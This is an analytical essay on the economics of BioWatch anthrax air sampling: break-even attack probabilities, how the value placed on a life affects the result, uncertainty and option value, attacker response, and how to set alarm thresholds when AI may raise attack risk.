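A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, provides a rough check on one of the steps. Disraelly (2014), in *BioWatch Analysis of Alternatives*, told Congress that air samplers would detect about half or less of the outdoor attacks the institute modelled. That figure assumes that the attack happens where there are samplers, and it leaves out the chance that officials hesitate or the medicine arrives late. A q of 0.5 is therefore generous, even if p counts only attacks in BioWatch cities that use agents on its list.

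### How much an earlier response saves

The usual source for the preventable loss is *The Economic Impact of a Bioterrorist Attack* (Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, 1997), a paper by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that predates BioWatch. It models an attack in which 100,000 people in a suburb of a major city inhale anthrax spores. Half of them develop the disease, and 32,875 die if there is no preventive treatment programme.

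Timing matters because each day's delay means more people fall ill before they can take preventive antibiotics. In the model, 5% of cases begin on the first day after exposure, 20% on the second, 35% on the third, 20% on the fourth and the rest later. The researchers assumed that 90% of the people exposed would take part in the programme, and that treatment would protect 90% to 95% of them. Since nobody would know exactly who had been exposed, 5 to 15 unexposed people would take the medicine for every exposed person who did.

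They then valued each death at the earnings and housework that an average person would have produced over the rest of their life. Discounting later years at 3% a year gave $790,440 per death, and at 5% gave $544,160. They added the medical costs avoided and subtracted the cost of the programme to get the preventable loss for each starting day.

| Day on which effective treatment begins | Preventable loss, high estimate | Preventable loss, low estimate |
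|---|---|---|
| 0 (day of the attack) | $22.4 billion | $14.4 billion |
| 1 | $20.1 billion | $12.8 billion |
| 2 | $15.9 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 3 | $8.4 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 4 | $4.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 5 | $2.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 6 | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion |

The steepest drop comes between day 2 and day 3, when the most people fall ill. A day gained then is worth about seven times as much as a day gained between day 5 and day 6. Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that delay in starting treatment was the most important cause of larger losses.

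They also used an insurance analogy to estimate how much a government should spend in advance. A fair premium for house insurance equals the chance of a fire multiplied by the loss it would cause. Similarly, they multiplied the preventable loss from an attack by how much a measure would reduce the probability of one. If treatment could begin on the day of an attack, the preventable loss would be $22.4 billion. The fair premium for intelligence work that cut the probability of an attack from 1% to 0.1% a year would then be 0.009 × $22.4 billion, or about $201 million a year. Across all their cases, the premiums ranged from $3.2 million to $223.5 million. They chose the 1% starting point for illustration and said it was not an official estimate.

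These premiums are prices for making an attack less likely, so they don't measure the value of a detector, which leaves the probability unchanged but gets treatment started sooner. The premiums also fall as the response slows, which is odd. Preventing an attack would avoid the whole loss, $26.2 billion in the model, including the deaths that treatment comes too late to stop, so prevention should be worth more when the response is slow. The column of preventable losses does not have this problem, and the difference between two of its rows is the figure to use in the value formula.

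### A worked example

Suppose treatment would start on day 4 with doctors alone and on day 2 with air samplers. On the high estimate, starting two days earlier is worth $15.9 billion minus $4.2 billion, or $11.7 billion per attack. Suppose also that the system costs $80 million a year, the National Academies' estimate for BioWatch, that q is 0.5, and, for now, that false alarms cost nothing.

Comparing p = 0.3% a year with p = 1.5% a year shows what a fivefold increase would do. Both values come from the expert survey of epidemics and are used here only for that comparison.

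The system costs $80 million a year, so it breaks even when the annual probability of an attack is $80 million ÷ (0.5 × $11.7 billion), or about 1.4%. That is one such attack every 73 years on average. At 0.3%, the expected benefit is 0.003 × 0.5 × $11.7 billion, or $17.5 million a year, which is $62.5 million less than the cost. At 1.5%, the expected benefit is $87.6 million a year, which is $7.6 million more than the cost.

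| Chain probability (q) | Expected yearly benefit at p = 0.3% | Expected yearly benefit at p = 1.5% | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $3.5 million | $17.5 million | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | $17.5 million | $87.6 million | 1.4% |
| 1 | $35.0 million | $175.2 million | 0.7% |

A fivefold increase in p raises the system's value as much as a fivefold increase in q. A system with q at 0.1 and an attack probability of 1.5% is therefore worth the same as one with q at 0.5 and an attack probability of 0.3%. On these assumptions, even a perfect system would not pay for itself at an attack probability of 0.3%.

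False alarms raise p*. With q at 0.5, every $1 million a year they cost adds 0.017 percentage points to p*. The effect is therefore small if each alarm leads only to conference calls and further tests, but it could be very large if one led to mass treatment.

The two-day gain is an assumption, though a reasonable one. A simulation commissioned by the National Academies found that air sampling could bring antibiotics forward by two to three days in highly favourable circumstances. Disraelly also reported a two-day gain, but with later treatment, on day 3 with air sampling and day 5 if the warning came from diagnosing patients. In the 1997 table, treating on day 3 instead of day 5 is worth only $6.4 billion, which raises p* from 1.4% to 2.5%. Using the low estimates for days 2 and 4 instead gives a p* of 2.1%.

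### The value placed on a life

The example mixes prices from different years. Kaufmann and colleagues used future earnings in 1990 dollars, hospital charges from 1993 and drug prices from 1996, while the $80 million is a 2009 estimate. This understates the benefit, because a dollar bought more in the 1990s. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), a guide for economists at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives a price index that rose about 93% between 1995 and 2025. If we treat all the 1997 figures as 1995 dollars, the two days are worth about $22.5 billion in 2025 dollars. Using that value and BioWatch's present budget of about $89 million lowers p* from 1.4% to 0.8%.

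The way the model values a death makes a larger difference. Counting lost earnings puts a very low value on a retired person's death and ignores how much people want to stay alive. US agencies now use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $60 to reduce that risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $6 million to prevent one death on average. Kearsley gives HHS's central estimate for 2026 as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

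To use this figure, we need to convert the $11.7 billion into a number of lives. In the model, 17,250 of the deaths are among people whose symptoms would begin on day 3 or day 4. If 90% of them take part in the programme and the treatment protects 95% of participants, starting on day 2 instead of day 4 saves about 14,700 lives. Those lives account for nearly all of the $11.7 billion when valued at $790,440 each, and are worth about $208 billion at $14.1 million each.

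| Method of valuing the two days gained | p* if q = 0.1 | p* if q = 0.5 | p* if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings, original prices, $80 million system | 6.8% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Lost earnings, 2025 prices, $89 million system | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Value of a statistical life, $89 million system | 0.43% | 0.09% | 0.04% |

With q at 0.5, HHS's low and high values give a p* of 0.18% and 0.06%, so the system would be worth its cost at an attack probability of 0.3%, before any increase from AI. It would save an average of 22 lives a year at about $4 million each, but it would save none in almost every year and thousands in a very few.

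In consistent prices, switching between lost earnings and the official value of life changes p* by a factor of about nine, which is more than the fivefold rise in risk that experts associated with one advance in AI. People who agree about AI could therefore still disagree about BioWatch because they value lives differently. The official value is the better choice for a public programme, because the government uses it to decide how much to spend on other risks to life. But a low p* in this table also depends on an attack that exposes 100,000 people, a two-day gain at the most valuable moment, and a response that reaches nearly everyone.

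The National Academies calculated how many lives BioWatch would have to save in an attack to justify its cost. They estimated the cost over ten years at $600 million in present value, which counts future amounts for less than the same amounts today. At $6.3 million per life, saving one life in each of those years would be worth $44.8 million in present value. BioWatch would therefore have to save an average of 13.4 lives a year. Dividing 13.4 by the annual probability of an attack gives the number of lives it would have to save in an attack.

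| System | Lives to save per attack if p = 10% | If p = 1% | If p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioWatch as it was | 134 | 1,340 | 13,398 |
| Planned automated system, full deployment | 447 | 4,466 | 44,661 |

Here p is the probability of an attack that BioWatch could detect, so it already includes some of the steps in the chain. The two methods give fairly consistent results. If catching an attack saves 14,700 lives, BioWatch would have to catch and act on about nine attacks in ten to break even when p is 0.1%. At 1%, one in eleven would be enough. The automated system that DHS cancelled in 2014 could not have broken even at 0.1%, because it would have needed to save more people than die in the entire 1997 scenario.

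The committee called its method conservative because it counted only deaths. Early warning might also prevent illness and some economic disruption. The committee cited an estimate that the 2003 SARS outbreak cost $40 billion or more worldwide. People also seem willing to pay about twice as much to reduce risks that they dread and cannot control, which would halve the number of lives a detector must save to pay for itself. But detecting an attack would not stop all the disruption, and might start some of it sooner.

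### The size of the attack

The preventable loss depends heavily on how many people an attacker exposes. When Kaufmann and colleagues reduced the number from 100,000 to 10,000, patient-related losses fell to a tenth, but the cost of treating people who had not been exposed did not fall with them. At the lower number, a treatment programme that began on day 4 or later cost more than it saved. The value of starting on day 2 instead of day 4 also falls to roughly a tenth, because most of the programme's cost is incurred whichever day it starts. In the worked example, this raises p* from 1.4% to about 14% a year. With the official value of life and the present budget, p* rises from 0.09% to about 0.9%.

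For an attack as small as the anthrax letters of 2001, even certainty would not be enough. If a similar attack happened every year and BioWatch prevented all five deaths, the lives saved would be worth about $70 million, less than the programme costs. (BioWatch could not have done so, since its samplers do not monitor the post.)

Simple multiplication suggests that a release exposing a million people would reduce p* tenfold, to about 0.14% in the original example. A larger release would also be more likely to reach a sampler, which would reduce p* further. But the National Academies doubted that health officials could give antibiotics to hundreds of thousands of people, let alone several million, within 48 hours of deciding to do so. If the antibiotics arrived late, many people whom an early warning could have saved would die anyway.

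A single estimate of p is therefore of little use without an attack size. AI could make small attacks much more common without making very large ones much more likely, which would add little to the value of air samplers. An analyst can account for this by calculating p × q × preventable loss for each size of attack and adding the results.

### Later studies of anthrax surveillance

Economists returned to the question after the 2001 anthrax letters, and their answers differ mostly because they assumed different attacks. Braithwaite, Fridsma and Roberts (2006), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Strategies to Reduce Mortality from an Intentional Release*, simulated one attack that exposed 100,000 people at a single site and another that exposed 100 people at several sites, like the letters. They compared vaccinating everyone in advance with running an emergency surveillance and response system,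 using waiting for someone to discover the attack as the baseline. If a large attack was certain, the emergency system cost $73 for each year of life saved, compared with $29,600 for vaccination. If an attack was unlikely or small, neither was cost-effective.

Braithwaite and colleagues conclude that such measures are cost-effective only when large exposures are certain, whereas in the worked example above a probability far below certainty is enough. Both analyses find that the measures become more cost-effective as an attack becomes more likely, and both results depend on how much an analyst is willing to pay for a year of life. Braithwaite and colleagues also found that a faster response saved more lives than better surveillance. That fits the 1997 table, in which only the day treatment begins matters, regardless of which part of the system saved the time.

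*Cost-effectiveness of defending against bioterrorism* (Fowler and colleagues, 2005) examined treatment rather than detection, but it shows how much an estimate can depend on its assumptions. It compared vaccination with antibiotics for anthrax in a city of five million. According to *Postexposure shot and antibiotics make best anthrax defense*, an article from the infectious disease research centre CIDRAP, the study assumed a 1% yearly risk of a large release and that 10% of the population would get anthrax. That means 500,000 cases, ten times as many as in the 1997 model. If the chance of an attack were the same in both models, the expected number of cases each year would also be ten times as high.

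In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) studied syndromic surveillance, which tracks symptoms and clinic visits. They noted that a one-day delay in treatment early in an outbreak could lead to thousands more deaths. They found that when syndromic surveillance detected a substantial share of outbreaks before doctors did, it also produced false alarms. The National Academies used that work in their own simulation, with software set to give a false alarm every ten days. Syndromic surveillance detected 30% to 50% of attacks before doctors did, but it brought treatment forward by an average of half a day or less, and officials could easily spend that long checking whether the signal was real.

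McBrien, Kleinman and colleagues found a much larger benefit (*Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks*, 2010). They added cases from three simulated anthrax attacks for every day of 2003 to real records of clinic visits in eastern Massachusetts, then tested seven detection methods. Detecting an attack within the first three days saved about 1,400 lives and $18 billion compared with discovering it on day nine.

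That is about a tenth of the lives in the worked example but a larger sum of money. The main reason is again the dollar value of a life, which McBrien and colleagues set at $7.3 million. They also placed a high value on avoiding long-term illness among survivors. With $18 billion, an $80 million system and q at 0.5, the formula gives a p* of 0.9%.

This comparison favours the detector because it assumes that doctors would take until day 9 to detect the attack, whereas Disraelly put clinical detection of anthrax at day 4. The difference matters because in the simulation by McBrien and colleagues, detection on any of the first three days had about the same effect, and a delay from day 4 to day 5 did more harm than a delay from day 1 to day 2. In the 1997 model, by day 4 it is too late to prevent most of the avoidable loss. The models differ in how soon people fall ill after exposure, and detecting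 an outbreak two days sooner at its start could be worth billions of dollars in the 1997 model and very little in the McBrien model. McBrien and colleagues also assumed that everyone at risk would have antibiotics within a day of detection and that the antibiotics would always work, which they acknowledged was idealised.

The Institute for Defense Analyses compared the options most directly. In its study, Disraelly estimated that air sampling with laboratory tests would cost $3.7 billion over 20 years for 50 cities, or about $185 million a year. Relying on doctors' diagnoses, with better reporting, would cost about $43 million over the same period. That figure is low because the hospitals and laboratories already exist and the estimate excludes the cost of running them. Diagnosis would also catch every attack eventually, but with more casualties because treatment would start later. The institute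 found that diagnosis was worth its cost whatever the risk of attack. Whether air sampling was worth its cost depended on how likely an attack was and how much a life was worth.

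## What if the probability is more uncertain, not just higher?

The break-even calculation compares p* with a single attack probability, but officials have no estimate they can trust. AI has made the probability harder to estimate because models improve faster than researchers can test their effect on attackers. This uncertainty can change a detector's value even if the best guess stays the same. It can raise the average of the possible probabilities, which is the relevant figure when officials can't revise their decision later. If they can revise it, the uncertainty can also make it worth starting small and learning more.

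### The average and the median

Suppose officials think the yearly attack probability is equally likely to be 0.03%, 0.3% or 3%. The median is 0.3%, but the average is 1.11%, because 3% is much further above 0.3% than 0.03% is below it. That average is nearly four times what it would be if officials were certain the probability was 0.3%.

A detector's expected benefit is proportional to p, so it depends on the average of the possible probabilities, not on how far apart they are. In the worked example, with q at 0.5 and a preventable loss of $11.7 billion, the three probabilities give expected benefits of about $2 million, $18 million and $176 million a year. These average $65 million, the same as the benefit at the average probability of 1.11%.

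In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) made this argument about nuclear power plant failures. He imagined a definitive number that a person, if they knew it, would use as their probability of a failure. Someone who is unsure of that number and must decide without learning more should use the mean of its possible values, not the median.

Published forecasts usually report the median. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The researchers did not report the average, but these figures mean it was at least 0.33%. How far it exceeds that depends mainly on the top quarter of answers. The table assumes that the other three quarters averaged 0.002%, 0.1% and 0.6%. The forecasts were for epidemics, not anthrax, so the table applies the results to the worked example only to show the arithmetic.

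| Average answer in the top quarter | Average of all answers | Expected yearly benefit of an $80 million detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the lowest possible) | 0.43% | $25 million |
| 2% | 0.68% | $40 million |
| 5% | 1.4% | $83 million |
| 10% | 2.7% | $157 million |

The median is 0.3% in every row, yet the detector is a clear loss in the first and a clear gain in the last. If the answers above the median follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 1.4%. Gaps of this size between the median and the mean occur in surveys about rare disasters. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control.

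A group's average can also be too high. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random error pushes the average forecast, but not the median, towards 50%. Someone who believes the risk is 0.01% might carelessly answer 1%, but could not err as far downwards, because a probability cannot be less than zero. In a survey of 77 people, a single answer of 50% would add 0.65 percentage points to the average, more than twice the median that Parry and colleagues found.

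How to combine forecasts depends on why they differ. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put the probability of an event at 1% and 10%. A popular method, averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, gives about 3.2%, while the plain average is 5.5%. If the two experts are equally likely to be right, a detector's expected benefit is halfway between its benefit at 1% and its benefit at 10%, so the plain average is correct. If the high forecast is probably a mistake, officials should give it less weight in the average.

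A similar disagreement arose over the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, in which DHS used a computer model to compare the risks from 28 biological agents. The model represented many probabilities as ranges. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and called the ranges an unnecessary complication because using only the average of each would have left the analysis unchanged. DHS (2008) accepted the mathematics but replied that averages alone would "grossly overstate our confidence" in the results. The Council's point holds for a single decision that nobody can revisit, but the ranges become useful when officials can still gather evidence or change the plan.

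### Decisions that officials can revise

Suppose q is about 0.34 instead of 0.5 for the $80 million system in the worked example, which makes p* 2%. Officials think there is an 80% chance that the annual attack probability is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. The average is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.08%.

Since the average probability of 1.08% is below the break-even 2%, building the system now and keeping it would lose an average of about $37 million a year. It would lose $76 million a year if the probability is 0.1% and gain $120 million a year if it is 5%. If officials could find out which was true before deciding, they would build only if the probability was 5%. That would give them a 20% chance of gaining $120 million a year, for an average gain of $24 million a year.

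That $24 million is the value of information, which is how much the average result improves when officials learn something before choosing. It is also the most they should pay, per year of operation, to learn the attack probability. Howard showed that knowing whether an event will happen is worth at least as much as knowing its probability. Someone who knew each January whether an attack was coming that year could run the detector only in years with an attack, and would gain about $42 million a year on average.

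Option value is the benefit of being able to make or change a decision later, when more is known. Suppose officials can run a pilot for $8 million a year, and that after two years they will know which probability is right. Suppose also that the full system has the staff and equipment to start today. A pilot would keep them ready, so officials could expand it as soon as they knew the right probability. If officials waited without a pilot, the staff would leave, and starting the system after the two-year wait would take three more years. The table shows the total result over ten years, in millions of dollars, assuming that the pilot is too small to detect an attack.

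| Plan | If p is 0.1% | If p is 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build now and keep it | −760 | +1,200 | −368 |
| Build now, close after two years if p is 0.1% | −152 | +1,200 | +118 |
| Wait two years, then build if p is 5% | 0 | +600 | +120 |
| Run a pilot for two years, then expand if p is 5% | −16 | +944 | +176 |

The pilot gains $56 million more than waiting, which is its option value. Building now and closing later does about as well as waiting, but only if officials would close the system. They might not, since BioWatch has kept running despite more than twenty years of doubts about its value. The pilot also risks lives by delaying the full system. If the probability of an attack is 5% a year, there is nearly a 10% chance of one during the two years before the full system is ready.

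The evidence also has to be accurate enough to change the decision. If it points to the right case 80% of the time, a result pointing to 5% makes the two cases equally likely. The average probability is then 2.55%, which is high enough to justify building, and the pilot gains about $40 million over the ten years instead of $176 million. If the evidence is right only 70% of the time, the same result raises the average to only 1.9%. Officials would then decide not to build regardless of the result, and the $16 million spent on the pilot would be wasted.

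### What could officials learn in time?

Repeating the Active Site trial could provide evidence. The original cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with $24 million a year. Suppose a repeat found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and officials raised their estimate in the same proportion as the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues, who went from 0.3% to 0.7%. The example's average would then rise from 1.08% to about 2.5%, enough to justify building. However, the forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Even for 2030, three-quarters of them predicted that no more than 15% of novices with AI would succeed.

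Laboratory trials also leave much of the uncertainty unresolved. After learning the first trial's results, respondents lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more than their estimates of outbreak risk. This makes sense, because the trial measured skill and not motive. Their risk estimates also moved much closer together, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some of the agreement may come from people deferring to the group.

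Officials could learn more about motive from evidence about attempted attacks, and Righetti noted that government agencies have private information that might help. He gave the example of ricin, a plant toxin. Public records show about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, while some specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If agencies can count abandoned and foiled plots as well as attacks, they have far more cases to learn from.

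Officials would learn very little from a few more years without an attack. A year without one is 99.9% likely if the annual probability is 0.1%, and still 95% likely if it is 5%. The table uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, to show how attack-free years would lower the 20% chance that officials gave the 5% figure.

| Further years without an attack | Chance that p is 5% | Average p |
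|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.08% |
| 2 | 18% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.90% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.74% |
| 20 | 8% | 0.51% |

An attack would change the estimate of p much more, raising the chance that p is 5% from 20% to 93% and the average to 4.6%. Howard found the same effect with nuclear plants, where one failure in a group thought to be very safe could sharply raise the probability that a second plant would fail. The National Research Council went further, arguing that a first bioterrorist attack would change every assumption in the DHS model, so the old analysis would no longer apply. Such evidence would come too late to help the victims of the first attack, though it could help in preparing for a second.

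### Extreme and invented probabilities

An average is sensitive to extreme possibilities, and people can nearly always imagine a worse one. An event that is a thousand times as harmful as another but a thousandth as likely adds just as much to the expected loss. Righetti compared several ways of estimating how many people an epidemic started by an attacker would kill, and most gave an average between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so a large part of the expected harm came from the events with the least evidence.

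This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but an extreme possibility does not justify every detector. A detector's value includes only the harm it would prevent. The chance of a terrible viral epidemic does not make a sampler that tests for anthrax more valuable. Even in a huge anthrax release, the sampler's benefit would be limited by how many people health officials could treat in time. The possibility of an extreme attack may also strengthen the case for vaccines or for preventing attacks, which might be better uses of the money.

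Another objection is that the probabilities are largely invented. Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, described a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast catastrophic risks. For most questions about biological weapons, most forecasters counted only past events that would have met the question's definition, which gave a historical frequency of zero. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from disease by 2100 was 0.012%. The median among seven specialists in biological risk was 1.01%, more than 80 times as high. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular causes, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons, so at least one group may not have connected its overall estimate with its estimates of the causes.

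Multiplying such numbers can make a guess look like a measurement, but officials rely on some probability even when they don't state one. An official who rejects a detector with a p* of 2% is acting as if the average probability is below 2%, while buying it assumes a higher one. The calculation makes these assumptions explicit.

### Choosing without a single probability

Some theorists think the problem is using a single number at all. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2018) begins with two urns of black and white balls. We know that exactly half the balls in the first urn are black, but we know nothing about the mix in the second. A standard calculation could put the chance of drawing black at 50% for both, although the evidence behind the two figures is very different. Many people would rather bet on the first urn. The probability of an attack is more like the chance of drawing black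 from the second.

Officials could instead use a range of probabilities. *Decision analysis with indeterminate probabilities* describes a method where people give lower and upper probabilities and say how confident they are in each. Officials can then look for a plan that is acceptable across the range, even if it is not the best for any one probability. For example, they might refuse to lose more than $50 million over ten years if p is 0.1%, and want to gain at least $800 million if it is 5%. Of the five plans above, only the pilot meets both conditions. Officials would not need to say which probability was more likely, but someone would still have to choose the limits, and different limits could favour a different plan.

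Another method is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in the same case. The pilot's largest regret is $256 million, because building at once would gain that much more if p is 5%. Building now and closing the system if p proves low has a largest regret of $152 million, so it ranks higher than the pilot under this method. However, the method ignores how likely each case is. The same plan would still rank higher if there were only one chance in a thousand that p was 5%, and almost everyone would then regard the $152 million as wasted.

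Officials can still use expected value and avoid much of this difficulty if they test how much their conclusion depends on the doubtful number. In the example, the pilot has the highest average result of the five plans whenever the chance that p is 5% lies between about 4% and 35%. Officials only have to agree that the chance is somewhere in that range, and don't have to defend the figure of 20%. Building now and keeping the system has a higher average result than never building only if the chance is above 39%.

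### Attackers who respond to defences

All these calculations assume that the probability of an attack doesn't depend on defences, just as the probability of an earthquake doesn't. But attackers can learn about defences and change their plans, and the National Research Council thought that the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment had ignored this. DHS used an event tree, which divides an attack into steps, such as the choice of agent and target, and gives each branch a probability. Experts supplied the probabilities for the attackers' choices, but the Council argued that these should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It recommended models in which attackers observe American defences and choose whatever best serves their aims, and advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had fixed its faults.

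DHS (2008) replied that intelligence analysts had already considered the attackers' aims and decisions when they estimated the probabilities. It also objected that two of the Council's proposed models assumed an attacker who always knew which choice would do the most harm, which would turn the assessment into worst-case planning. DHS argued that even the US government could not always predict the effects of an attack, and that terrorists were unlikely to do better. A realistic model would need data on what attackers believed would happen, and DHS said such data did not exist.

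DHS also commissioned a note from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. They argued that any estimate of attack probability assumes the defences in place at the time, and that analysts can simply reassess it when the defences change. They cited research that found countermeasures to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter attackers from using the missiles. Of seven specialists they consulted, five agreed that event trees and related methods were useful for studying terrorism, and the other two wanted to add other methods. But not all seven knew the DHS assessment, so the specialists commented on the methods in general.

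The two sides disagreed less than they appeared to. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the Council's report, called event trees insufficient when used "alone", which does not rule out using them with other models. After the final report appeared, DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. Researchers have since developed a compromise called adversarial risk analysis. As *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes, it combines game theory with risk analysis and does not assume that each side knows what the other knows. This answers part of DHS's objection, though analysts still have to estimate what attackers want and believe.

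Attackers' response to a detector can raise or lower its value. In the example, building the system now and keeping it has an expected benefit of $43 million a year, against a cost of $80 million. If the sensors led half the attackers to choose a city without samplers, the benefit would fall to about $22 million and p* would rise from 2% to 4%.

Deterrence would have the opposite effect, because preventing an attack saves far more than detecting it. In the 1997 anthrax model, an attack still costs about $22 billion when treatment starts on day 4, while the detector saves an average of only $4 billion per attack. If the sensors deterred one attack in five altogether, the expected benefit would rise to about $82 million a year, just enough to cover their cost.

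No one has good evidence for either response, so an analyst should calculate the value under both. DHS's description of attackers as poorly informed also dates from 2008. If AI helps attackers plan, some may become more like the well-informed adversary in the Council's models.

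## Does a higher attack probability make an alarm more believable?

Officials need to estimate the probability of an attack when they decide whether to pay for a detector. They need an estimate again each time the detector raises an alarm, because the chance that the alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. A rise in the probability of an attack can justify paying for the detector even if nearly all its alarms would still be false.

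### From a yearly probability to a single alarm

In the worked example, an $80 million system was a poor investment at an attack probability of 0.3% a year and a marginally good one at 1.5%. Suppose half of all attacks set off an alarm and the system also raises ten false alarms a year. At 0.3%, it raises an average of 0.003 × 0.5 = 0.0015 real alarms a year. The predictive value of an alarm, meaning the share of alarms that are real, is therefore 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. At 1.5% it is 0.075%, or about one in 1,300, so more than 99.9% of alarms are still false.

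Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that separates the prior from the quality of the alarm:

odds that an alarm is real = odds of an attack before the alarm × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an alarm indicates an attack. At 0.3% a year, the chance of an attack on any one day is about 1 in 122,000. The chance of an alarm that day is 50% if there is an attack and 10 ÷ 365, or 2.7%, if there is none, so the likelihood ratio is about 18. An alarm is substantial evidence because it makes an attack about 18 times as likely, but that raises the chance of an attack to only about 1 in 6,700.

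If the prior probability of an attack rises fivefold, the odds that an alarm is real also rise fivefold, however good or bad the detector is. The detector's expected benefit rises fivefold too, but that calculation credits each real alarm with $11.7 billion in avoided losses. Predictive value weights real and false alarms equally, so the same increase can settle the decision to buy the detector but be of little help to an official who has a positive result.

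The figure of ten false alarms a year is close to the official average. GAO's *BioWatch Technical Capabilities* reports 149 Actionable Results from 2003 to 2014, or 12.4 a year. But there were none in the last two of those years, after DHS changed its tests, so the average probably overstates the later rate. If the true rate were 1.5 a year, the chance of two years without an alarm would be 5%, and it would be lower still at higher rates. The table shows how much the rate matters.

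| False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real if p = 0.3% | Share if p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4 (BioWatch average, 2003–2014) | 0.012% | 0.06% |
| 10 (worked example) | 0.015% | 0.075% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 (one a decade) | 1.5% | 7% |
| 0.0075 (one every 133 years) | 17% | 50% |

Cutting false alarms from 12.4 to 1.5 a year raises an alarm's credibility more than a fivefold rise in attack probability does, provided the system still detects as many attacks. Software that better distinguishes an attack from the normal background would help in the same way. Even so, for an alarm to have an even chance of being real, false alarms would have to be as rare as real ones, which means one every 133 years if the annual attack probability is 1.5%.

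A credible threat against one city would be much more useful to its officials than news that AI has made attacks five times as likely everywhere, because a specific warning can raise the prior far more than a general trend can. Suppose intelligence agencies think there is a 1% chance of an attack on a particular city this week. If the ten yearly false alarms fall evenly across 30 cities, that city has a false alarm in about 0.6% of weeks. An alarm there would have a 44% chance of being real.

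### Should the alarm threshold fall?

If attacks become more likely, it makes sense to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. A simple model shows how many more. Suppose a detector gives one reading a day. On ordinary days the readings follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack shifts the curve up by 2, and the detector raises an alarm whenever the reading is above a threshold, h. With d as the chance of an attack on a given day, the average cost of the two kinds of error is:

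daily cost = (1 − d) × chance of a false alarm × cost of a false alarm + d × chance of a miss × cost of a miss

Lowering the threshold slightly adds some false alarms and prevents some misses. At the best threshold, the cost of the extra false alarms exactly equals the saving from the extra detections:

(1 − d) × height of the ordinary curve at h × cost of a false alarm = d × height of the attack curve at h × cost of a miss

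For these two bell curves, the attack curve is e^(2h − 2) times as high as the ordinary curve at any point h. Substituting this and solving for h gives:

h = 1 + ½ × ln[((1 − d) × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (d × cost of a miss)]

Because d is tiny, multiplying it by five divides the bracketed expression by almost exactly five. The best threshold therefore falls by (ln 5) ÷ 2, or about 0.8 standard deviations, whatever the two costs are.

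The consequences depend on where the threshold started. If it started at 4.0, detection rises from 2% of attacks to 12%, and false alarms become 22 times as common because a bell curve is very thin four standard deviations from its centre. A starting threshold of 4.0 is right only if a false alarm is extremely expensive. At p = 0.3% a year and with a miss costing $11.7 billion, the formula gives 4.0 if each false alarm costs about $39 million, and 2.2 if each costs $1 million.

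| Cost of a false alarm | Best threshold as p rises from 0.3% to 1.5% | Attacks detected | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39 million | 4.0 → 3.2 | 2% → 12% | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| $1 million | 2.2 → 1.4 | 43% → 74% | 5.5 → 31 |

If each false alarm costs $1 million, the lower threshold adds about 26 false alarms a year, which cost $26 million. At the new attack probability, the extra detections are worth about $54 million a year on average, so the benefit of lowering the threshold exceeds the cost.

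Lowering the threshold also cancels most of the gain in credibility. If the threshold stayed at 2.2, a fivefold rise in the attack probability would multiply the odds that an alarm is real by five. When the threshold falls to 1.4, many alarms come from weaker readings, and the odds are only about one and a half times their original level. In the $39 million case they rise by just 16%. For a reading exactly at the best threshold, the odds of being real always equal the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, whatever the attack probability. Officials who respond sensibly to a greater threat should therefore expect many more alarms that are hardly more believable than before.

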